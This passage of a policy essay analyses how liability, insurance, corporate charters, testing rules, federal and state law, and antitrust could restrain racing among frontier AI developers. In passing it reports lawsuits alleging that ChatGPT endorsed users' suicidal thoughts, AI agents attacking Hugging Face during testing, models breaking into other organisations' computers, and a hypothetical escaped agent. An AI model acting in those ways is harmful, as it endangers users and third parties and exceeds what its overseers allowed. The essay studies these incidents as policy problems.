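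Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reported that a San Francisco judge grouped the Raine case with about a dozen others in early 2026 so that one court could handle their shared evidence and legal questions. According to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), the plaintiffs claim that ChatGPT was a defective product, unreasonably dangerous because it reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts. In November 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* reported that the families were still learning whether the law could hold the company responsible.

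By then OpenAI had removed GPT-4o, the model at issue in these cases, from ChatGPT. A court that takes more than a year to decide can still compensate a family, but it is too late to correct a product the company has replaced. The Raine lawsuit may have had an earlier effect, however. OpenAI announced parental controls within weeks of the filing, and Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) reported that Bonta was "encouraged" by its response. Fourteen months later, Bonta sued the company over the Hugging Face attack.

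Proof is easier in these cases than in Shavell's example of the polluted town, because the company has a record of what its product wrote. Victims still have to show that the conversations caused the harm and that the company should have prevented it. OpenAI disputes the second point in a suit over a mass shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone.

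Judges can act quickly when the danger is specific. In April 2026 a woman told a San Francisco court that her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. Within days, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, a judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account locked and give her lawyers his chat logs. The judge could do this because the woman could name the person and the account. Someone who fears that an unreleased model will attack an unknown computer network can give a judge far fewer specifics.

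The number of lawsuits is growing. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes separate suits that eight state attorneys general filed against OpenAI on one day in October, accusing it of making unfounded claims about safety. Many of the legal claims resemble those that Meta settled two months earlier over teenagers' use of social media. That settlement suggests that such suits can eventually force a company to respond, but it came 14 years after Facebook bought Instagram.

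### What insurers will cover

An insurer can influence a company before anyone is hurt by inspecting its work, charging less if it is careful, and refusing cover if it isn't. Hartford Steam Boiler, founded in Connecticut in 1866 when steam boilers often exploded, sent engineers to inspect the boilers it insured. An owner who neglected a boiler could lose cover, so the insurer's efforts to avoid claims also protected the people working nearby.

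Some insurers are trying something similar with AI. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering a policy, through insurers at Lloyd's of London, that covers companies if their AI tools perform worse than expected. If a chatbot that had answered 95 percent of questions correctly dropped to 85 percent and a customer sued, the policy could pay the legal costs and damages. Another start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, combines insurance for AI agents with a safety standard and outside audits.

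Other insurers have tried to avoid the risk. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI from some business policies, although AIG said it had no plans to use such exclusions. Since January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered them clauses that exclude injury and damage arising from generative AI. A business could therefore discover only after an accident that its general liability policy doesn't cover a chatbot's mistakes.

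One reason for this reluctance is that a single fault can harm many customers at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1 percent chance a year of a $100,000 loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year, costing $10 million, and premiums of $1,200 per business would cover them in nearly every year. Now suppose all 10,000 businesses use the same AI model, and each year there is a 1 percent chance that a fault in it harms them all. The average annual loss is still $10 million, but in a year when the fault occurs, the insurer owes $1 billion and has collected $12 million in premiums.

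Insurers have little experience to help them price AI risks. Car insurers can draw on millions of past crashes, but few companies have made claims over AI, and a new model may behave differently from the last one. Insurance does little to encourage care if careful developers save little on premiums. Outsiders can't easily tell how much they save, because insurers usually negotiate premiums for unusual risks in private.

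Developers are harder to insure than their customers because one model can cause so many losses. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, though another source said the amount was much lower. Even $300 million is less than three days of OpenAI's revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate. CNAS recommends that governments help AI insurance markets emerge, but that help would be unnecessary if insurers were already competing to cover these risks.

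### From non-profit to public benefit corporation

A charter is supposed to influence a company by changing who makes its decisions and what they must consider. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit with no shareholders to pay. In its 2018 charter, it promised that if another project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing and help that project. The charter left OpenAI to judge when those conditions applied, and OpenAI has continued to compete.

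OpenAI, a non-profit, couldn't fund ever larger models from donations, so in 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary under its control. The first investors could receive at most 100 times their money, and anything beyond that would go to the non-profit. The directors' duty was to the mission, even if investors lost money.

The board used its power in November 2023 to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive, saying only that he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, many investors wanted him back, and he returned within five days, after which most of the board's members left. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed on behalf of a ChatGPT user, describes the dismissal as a decision about safety. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI found that the reason was a breakdown in trust, not product safety. Under either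 account, the board had the legal right to remove Altman but couldn't run the company without its staff and investors.

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26 percent of the shares and the right to appoint and remove the directors. The restructuring also removed the cap on investors' profits.

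Public benefit status by itself is a weak restraint. OpenAI and Anthropic are registered in Delaware, where the law only requires directors of public benefit companies to balance different interests in an informed and reasonable way. Shareholders with a large enough stake can sue if directors don't do this, but members of the public can't. A company can also give up the status, as Elon Musk's xAI did in 2024, according to CNBC.

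OpenAI accepted stronger conditions to win approval from the attorneys general of California and Delaware. On questions of safety and security, its directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, and a committee of the foundation's board can stop a release. These conditions go well beyond what the law requires of other public benefit corporations. But the Hugging Face attack happened nine months later, during testing, and Bonta's suit names the foundation as well as the company. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the eight states that sued in October 2026 went further, citing OpenAI's largely abandoned non-profit status as part of a façade of safety.

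Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, has a different safeguard, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust is run by a small group of trustees who own no shares in the company and choose their own successors. It holds a special class of stock that lets it elect some of the directors, and Anthropic designed this power to grow until the trust could elect a majority. These directors don't owe their positions to investors. However, Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent.

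| Arrangement | What it can require | What it has been seen to do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's non-profit board before 2025 | Dismissal of the chief executive | Dismissed Altman, then took him back |
| OpenAI's safety committee since 2025 | A halt to a release | Its part in the delays and pauses of 2026 is unclear |
| Public benefit status | Directors who weigh a public purpose | Left directors free to decide how much weight to give it |
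| Anthropic's trust | Directors whom investors didn't choose | Elected directors, but didn't prevent a looser safety policy |

### Anthropic's revised promise

The last entry refers to Anthropic's revision of its safety policy in February 2026. The original policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, regardless of what competitors did. Under the revised policy, according to Axios, Anthropic will delay a potentially catastrophic model "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

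Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping wouldn't have helped anyone while competitors were moving ahead. The company also promised to publish a plan for improving its safeguards and regular reports on the risks of its models.

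This reasoning fits Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which a firm that slows down alone reduces the danger only if it is in the lead. But it also means the promise restrains developers least when the race is close. If two developers each promise to delay a dangerous model when they are at least six months ahead, and each new release puts one of them ahead by two months, neither will ever have to delay. Anthropic also decides for itself whether its lead is significant, and admitting that it is could cost the company a great deal of revenue.

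Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, told Axios that all the laboratories "succumb to the incentives". He singled out Anthropic because it had talked so much about safety. He also blamed the companies for the race itself, saying they had stalled regulation for years instead of pushing to turn their voluntary commitments into law. Anthropic's argument that it can't safely stop alone strengthens this criticism, because a law could have required its American competitors to stop too.

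Even under the looser policy, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public in April 2026, as CNAS notes, after the model found a dangerous number of unknown security flaws in software. Weeks earlier, it had also given up government business by refusing to drop its limits on military use. Both decisions suggest that the people running the company will sometimes accept a commercial cost, but their successors could decide differently under the same charter and policy.

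## Which public rules could keep the benefits of competition and limit its harms?

A law can bind every developer in a country, unlike a charter or a company's promise. But competition fails in several ways, and a rule that corrects one failure may not correct the others. For example, making drug companies pay for every side effect would not help patients whose disease nobody is trying to treat.

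| What goes wrong | Rule that could help | Main weakness of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Firms don't pay for the harm they do | Stronger liability | Comes too late for irreversible harm |
| Buyers can't judge quality | Testing before release | Delays good products as well as bad ones |
| Rivals move faster than any of them wants | A limit on pace that binds them all | Doesn't bind foreign rivals |
| Rivals don't trust each other to slow down | Disclosure of internal capabilities to outsiders | Companies may hide what matters most |
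| Nobody can profit from meeting a need | Prizes and public research | Officials have to choose the need |

Liability interferes least with competition, because a firm can sell what it likes as long as it pays for the damage. But a disaster can cost more than the firm owns. As a partial remedy, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts add punitive damages when a small accident could easily have been an enormous one, to reflect the risk of the larger disaster.

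Suppose an escaped AI agent does $2 million of damage, and one such escape in a thousand would do $100 billion. That risk averages out to $100 million of harm per escape, for which victims could never collect damages, so the court would add it to the $2 million and order the developer to pay $102 million. The company would start paying for disasters while it still had money. But if the true odds are one in a million, the extra payment should be $100,000, and a jury has no good way to tell which estimate is right.

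Public money is well suited to funding safety work that no developer can sell. For example, it would help all the developers trust one another if outsiders could reliably check how much computing power a laboratory uses for training, but no developer would earn much by inventing a way to do this. A government could offer a prize for it, as several did for the pneumococcal vaccine.

### Why a tax on danger goes wrong

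Economists usually recommend correcting an externality with a tax equal to the harm it causes. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) ask whether such a tax would work when developers and officials honestly disagree about the danger.

In the earlier example, a product is worth $100 million if safe and does $1 billion of damage if unsafe. Suppose the developer can charge users everything the product is worth to them. A tax equal to all the harm would then normally give it the right incentive. But officials put the chance of harm at 20 percent and expect society to lose $120 million from a release, while the developer puts it at 2 percent and expects to make $78 million after the tax. The developer releases the product in good faith, because a tax due only if harm occurs has little effect on a developer that is sure its product is safe.

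Officials could instead charge developers in advance for the expected harm, using their own estimate. A charge of $200 million would stop this release whatever the developer believed about the harm. Setting the charge is harder when the best course is a limited trial, because it must then lead the developer to run a trial of the right size.

Suppose knowing whether a product is safe would be worth $10 million to society. The chance that a trial settles the question grows with the square root of the number of participants, reaching 50 percent at 2,500 people and 100 percent at 10,000. Each participant adds $1,000 of expected harm, after subtracting the benefit of using the product. The best trial has 2,500 participants. It causes $2.5 million of expected harm and produces knowledge worth $5 million on average, whereas the larger trial would cause $10 million of expected harm, as much as the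 knowledge is worth.

A developer wants the trial because a good result would let it sell to everyone. The more confident it is of a good result, the more people it will enrol, and the higher the charge that would hold it to 2,500:

| Developer | Expects a clear result to be worth | Net charge per participant that would produce a trial of 2,500 | People it enrols if everyone pays $1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|
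| Cautious | $12 million | $1,200 | About 1,800 |
| Confident | $16 million | $1,600 | About 3,300 |

A single charge is therefore wrong for both developers. If officials based each developer's charge on how confident it said it was, the confident one would gain by pretending to be cautious. It would then pay $1,200 per person and enrol about 4,400 people.

Guerreiro and his co-authors would replace the tax with limits, in two stages. If the expected harm is small enough compared with the benefit, the regulator lets the developer release the product to everyone immediately. Otherwise the regulator caps the trial, at 2,500 people in this example. Once everyone has seen the results, the regulator either approves a full release or orders the developer to withdraw the product. Officials don't need to know what the developer believes, because both developers would enrol as many people as the cap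 allows. The policy also works when a firm couldn't afford to pay for the harm.

More than 50 financial regulators have adopted limited trials under official supervision since Britain's did so in 2015. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos in April 2026 as a voluntary version of such a trial. They recall that people had thought it implausible that a firm would hold back a product to learn about risks to society.

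But their result depends on generous assumptions. They judge the outcome by the officials' beliefs and assume that developers are never more worried than officials. If the officials are wrong, the same policy keeps a good product off the market, as critics said the FDA did to 23andMe. The model also has only one developer, so it can't show how the policy would work in a race.

A more serious problem for AI is that a small trial protects the public only if harm depends on the number of users. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had no customers. For systems that can do damage from inside a laboratory, officials would need a rule that applies before or during training.

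Liability may still do better in ordinary cases. Guerreiro and his co-authors accept that it works well when developers know much more than officials, both roughly agree about the danger, and victims can trace the harm. In an earlier version of their research, they recommended combining mandatory tests with limited liability, according to Kellogg Insight's *The Dos and Don'ts of Regulating AI*.

### What testing costs: heart stents in Europe and America

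Every month of testing keeps a good product from people who could use it, and the cost of the tests keeps some products off the market. Libertarians have made this complaint about drug regulators for decades. It is hard to check, because nobody sees the products that regulation prevented.

Grennan and Town (2020), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, found a way round this problem by studying coronary stents, small tubes that hold open a narrowed artery in the heart. Between 2004 and 2013, a company could sell a stent in the European Union once a private certifying body accepted that it was safe. In the United States the FDA also wanted proof that it worked, which often required a large randomised trial. Europe therefore shows what companies would sell under the lighter rule:

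| | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Stents a doctor could choose from, on average | 39 | 11 |
| Arrival of stents sold in both markets | 10 months earlier | 10 months later |
| Share with a published clinical trial | 20% of those sold only in Europe | 85% |
| Average number of patients in a published trial | 280 for those sold only in Europe | 1,313 |

Europeans had more stents to choose from. Four-fifths of the models sold in Europe never reached America, and these made up 23 percent of the stents that European doctors used.

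To find out whether the American evidence was worth waiting for, Grennan and Town looked at monthly prices and purchases at many hospitals. Some stents on sale in Europe were going through American trials at the time, and others weren't. If doctors learned from the trials, European hospitals should have changed their behaviour towards the first group only. Use of those stents did become steadier over time and rise on average, while use of the others did neither. The stents companies chose for American trials were better on average from the start, but doctors seem to have been about equally unsure of both groups at first, so the difference probably reflects learning.

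Grennan and Town then built a model of how hospitals choose stents and used it to estimate the effects of other rules. Europe could have raised the total benefit to patients and firms by as much as 3 to 7 percent by requiring more testing. The best trial length in the model was at least 16 or 17 months longer than Europe required. At the industry's estimate of $1.6 million a month, the longer trials would have cost about $26 million more for each new stent product. American policy was statistically indistinguishable from the best policy in the model. Europe also benefited from the stricter American rules, since its gains from stents would have been 6.4 percent lower if the FDA had required as little evidence as European regulators did.

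This is good evidence that a demanding regulator can be worth the delay. But both places had the same safety standard, so the study compares stricter and looser requirements for proof that a product works. It doesn't show what would happen without safety rules. In an article for the London School of Economics, Grennan and Town urge caution about applying the result beyond stents. An AI developer may replace a model within months, so a trial that lasted 16 months longer would often end after the model had been replaced.

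Another finding from the same study matters more for AI. European doctors implanted these stents for years but learned almost nothing about their quality, because nobody systematically recorded which stent each patient had and how the patient fared. Bailey and OpenAI both expect people to learn from products in use, but that requires someone to collect the results. The study estimates that if records after release had been as informative as trials, at no extra cost, the gain would have been 15 to 18 percent, more than twice the gain from longer trials alone. AI developers already record most of what their models do, so requiring them to share the relevant records with independent researchers might teach the public more, and sooner, than a long delay before each release.

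### The rules in December 2026

American federal policy still leaves most decisions to the developers. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to give the government early access to new models. *Trump signs AI order after delay* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the voluntary review period had been cut to 30 days, from 90 in an earlier version. In August, officials went over the resulting framework with the leading companies. *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the White House did not plan to publish it, so only selected companies would know the details.

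Although the order disclaims any licensing requirement, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October analysis in Lawfare, argues that the government has created one in practice. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and it didn't let them return until 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A developer that has seen this happen to a rival is unlikely to treat a review as optional. If the analysis is right, the United States has a licensing requirement with no published conditions, so outsiders can't tell whether a refusal has anything to do with safety.

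On 29 September, the heads of six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, Meta and xAI) joined Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Each company is supposed to set up:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended;
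- an internal team that checks the controls;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the results.

Trump called this one-page accord "morally binding", but it contains no penalties, no limit on speed and no duty to publish what the auditors find. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility". According to Basu, The New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models started breaking into other organisations' computers. Internal controls achieve little if leaders can ignore them, so the outside auditor and the board committee are the parts of the accord most likely to matter.

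Gan uses his model of three racing laboratories to estimate how much audits could achieve without a common limit on research. If audits led every laboratory to raise the share of its computing power spent on safety from 5 to 25 percent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent. Adding the limit would lower it to 4 percent. These numbers come from an invented scenario, but the reason for the gap is plausible. In the model, laboratories race harder when they become safer, which cancels part of the improvement.

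In November, Amodei proposed going further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the laboratories, and let the government block risky training. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

The wait is the only part that directly limits speed. If a laboratory now produces a much stronger model every six months, and can't do other useful work in the meantime, a 75-day wait would stretch the cycle to about eight and a half months. In three years, the laboratory would produce four generations of models instead of six. A foreign developer six months behind that didn't have to wait would catch up within three generations, unless it relied on copying the leaders, in which case it would slow down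 too.

California and the European Union already have binding rules. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, and send officials summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of models. The law also protects employees who report dangers. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, secure them against theft, and report serious incidents.

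| | Binding? | Who tests the models | Limit on pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| US framework | Officially not | Government, for up to 30 days before release | None |
| White House Accord | No | Company and outside auditor | None |
| California's act | Yes | Mainly the company | None |
| EU's AI Act | Yes | Mainly the company | None |
| Amodei's plan | It would be | Outside evaluators, some inside the laboratory | A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days |

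The maximum penalty for a violation is $1 million in California and 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue in Europe. For OpenAI, the European maximum would be about $1.2 billion at its third-quarter revenue rate.

Guerreiro and his co-authors see Europe as closer to their two-stage policy because the AI Act provides for supervised trials. This slightly overstates the similarity, since developers can release a general-purpose model without anyone's approval. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, notes that the Act also has the advantage of raising the minimum standard for all developers together, so none of them loses customers to a rival by meeting it.

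Congress has considered similar duties. A discussion draft from June, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, has sections on transparency, independent audits and whistleblower protection.

### Would the leading companies write the rules for themselves?

Axios reported in December that Sacks had dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture". The economist George Stigler made the classic version of this argument in 1971, that industries often want regulation because it keeps competitors out.

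For example, between 1950 and 1974, the federal board that controlled American airline routes received 79 applications from companies that wanted to start scheduled services, and approved none. Passengers paid more as a result, and the established airlines fought to keep the system.

Rules can also protect large firms unintentionally, because much of the cost of compliance is the same for firms of any size. An audit that costs $10 million is trivial for Anthropic, which took in $17 billion in one quarter, but would use up half the money of a start-up with $20 million. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues estimated in 2022 that Europe's privacy law drove about a third of the apps out of Google's app store and halved the number of new ones. Losing some of those apps probably did little harm, but the fall in new ones is a concern for competition.

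Sacks's critics and supporters can both cite the American framework as evidence. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that large companies discussed the framework with officials behind closed doors, and that smaller laboratories were unhappy about the secrecy. But Politico described the cut from 90 days to 30 as the industry's latest victory in avoiding heavier oversight. At Boeing, too, capture meant that the regulator did less. Opposing new rules therefore doesn't protect the public from capture, since companies can just as easily use their influence to keep rules weak.

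Does Amodei's plan fit Sacks's description? Anthropic does have a motive, because a slower race would help the leading company, and Anthropic had more revenue than OpenAI when Amodei proposed the plan. But the waiting period would most burden the companies with the strongest models, and a newcomer without such a model would lose nothing. The risk assessments and the government's power to block training are more worrying, because they could become the kind of barrier Stigler described if they applied to small developers.

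Legislators can reduce this danger by exempting developers below a certain size. California imposes its heaviest duties only on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Legislators can also regulate safety without deciding who may compete, as Congress did when it deregulated the airlines in 1978 but kept the safety rules.

### When rivals agree to slow down

Companies could also agree on a common pace without waiting for Congress. But antitrust law exists to stop competitors from agreeing not to compete. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) explains that American courts automatically condemn some agreements, such as price fixing. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

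Much safety work should pass that test. Companies that share test methods or warn each other about accidents can still compete on everything else. Evan Miller, a lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than people assume, but fear of a lawsuit can still discourage them. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only models they had already released. Felstead suspects that they may have been worried about regulators.

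A joint pause is much riskier, because it looks like an agreement to restrict output. If the only two bakeries in a town agree to close on Mondays, people there can buy less bread, whatever the bakers' reasons. Felstead points out that OpenAI might break the law if it kept its charter's promise to stop competing with a safer project and start helping it.

Safety is also a poor defence in antitrust cases. In 1978 an engineers' association argued before the Supreme Court that it had banned its members from competing on price because low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court refused to consider whether competition itself was harmful, and said that this was a question for Congress. AI developers that agreed to pause because racing was dangerous would be making much the same argument as the engineers.

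*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Scripps News, September 2026) reports on a suit accusing the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers.

Felstead suggests several ways to make cooperation legally safer for companies. Congress could extend a law on joint research, which guarantees the rule of reason and limits damages, to cover agreements to restrict output, which it currently excludes. He would allow such agreements only in response to a specific danger, for a limited time and subject to review. Officials could also replace the guidelines on cooperation between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024, or review individual proposals in advance.

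Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have approached Congress and regulators about something broader, an antitrust exemption for a coordinated slowdown. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that seek both more safety rules and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked contributors to its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether existing law could already tell genuine safety cooperation from collusion.

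This suspicion is reasonable, because a pause can be profitable. Competition has been pushing down the price of the leading models. OpenAI, for example, cut its prices steeply in 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI now take in about $54 billion every six months. If a six-month pause prevented prices from falling by a fifth, their customers would pay about $11 billion more for the same use. Avoiding a disaster might be well worth that much, but the extra revenue gives the companies a reason to want a pause even when there is no danger.

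An exemption could also protect an agreement to do less about safety. In 2021 the European Commission found that Daimler, BMW and Volkswagen had agreed, in technical meetings about cleaning diesel exhaust, not to compete to clean it better than the law required. It fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million, while Daimler avoided a fine by revealing the cartel. AI companies that met to set a common safety standard could likewise agree on a low one. Gan notes that the White House Accord's promise of regular meetings on standards may already raise antitrust concerns.

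If officials allow joint pauses, they should limit the permission to training, so that it doesn't cover prices or how much safety work each company does. A law that sets the pace directly would avoid most of the antitrust problem, because companies can obey it without making any agreement with each other. They also don't need an antitrust exemption to lobby for such a law together, since American courts generally protect joint lobbying even when it aims to restrict competition.
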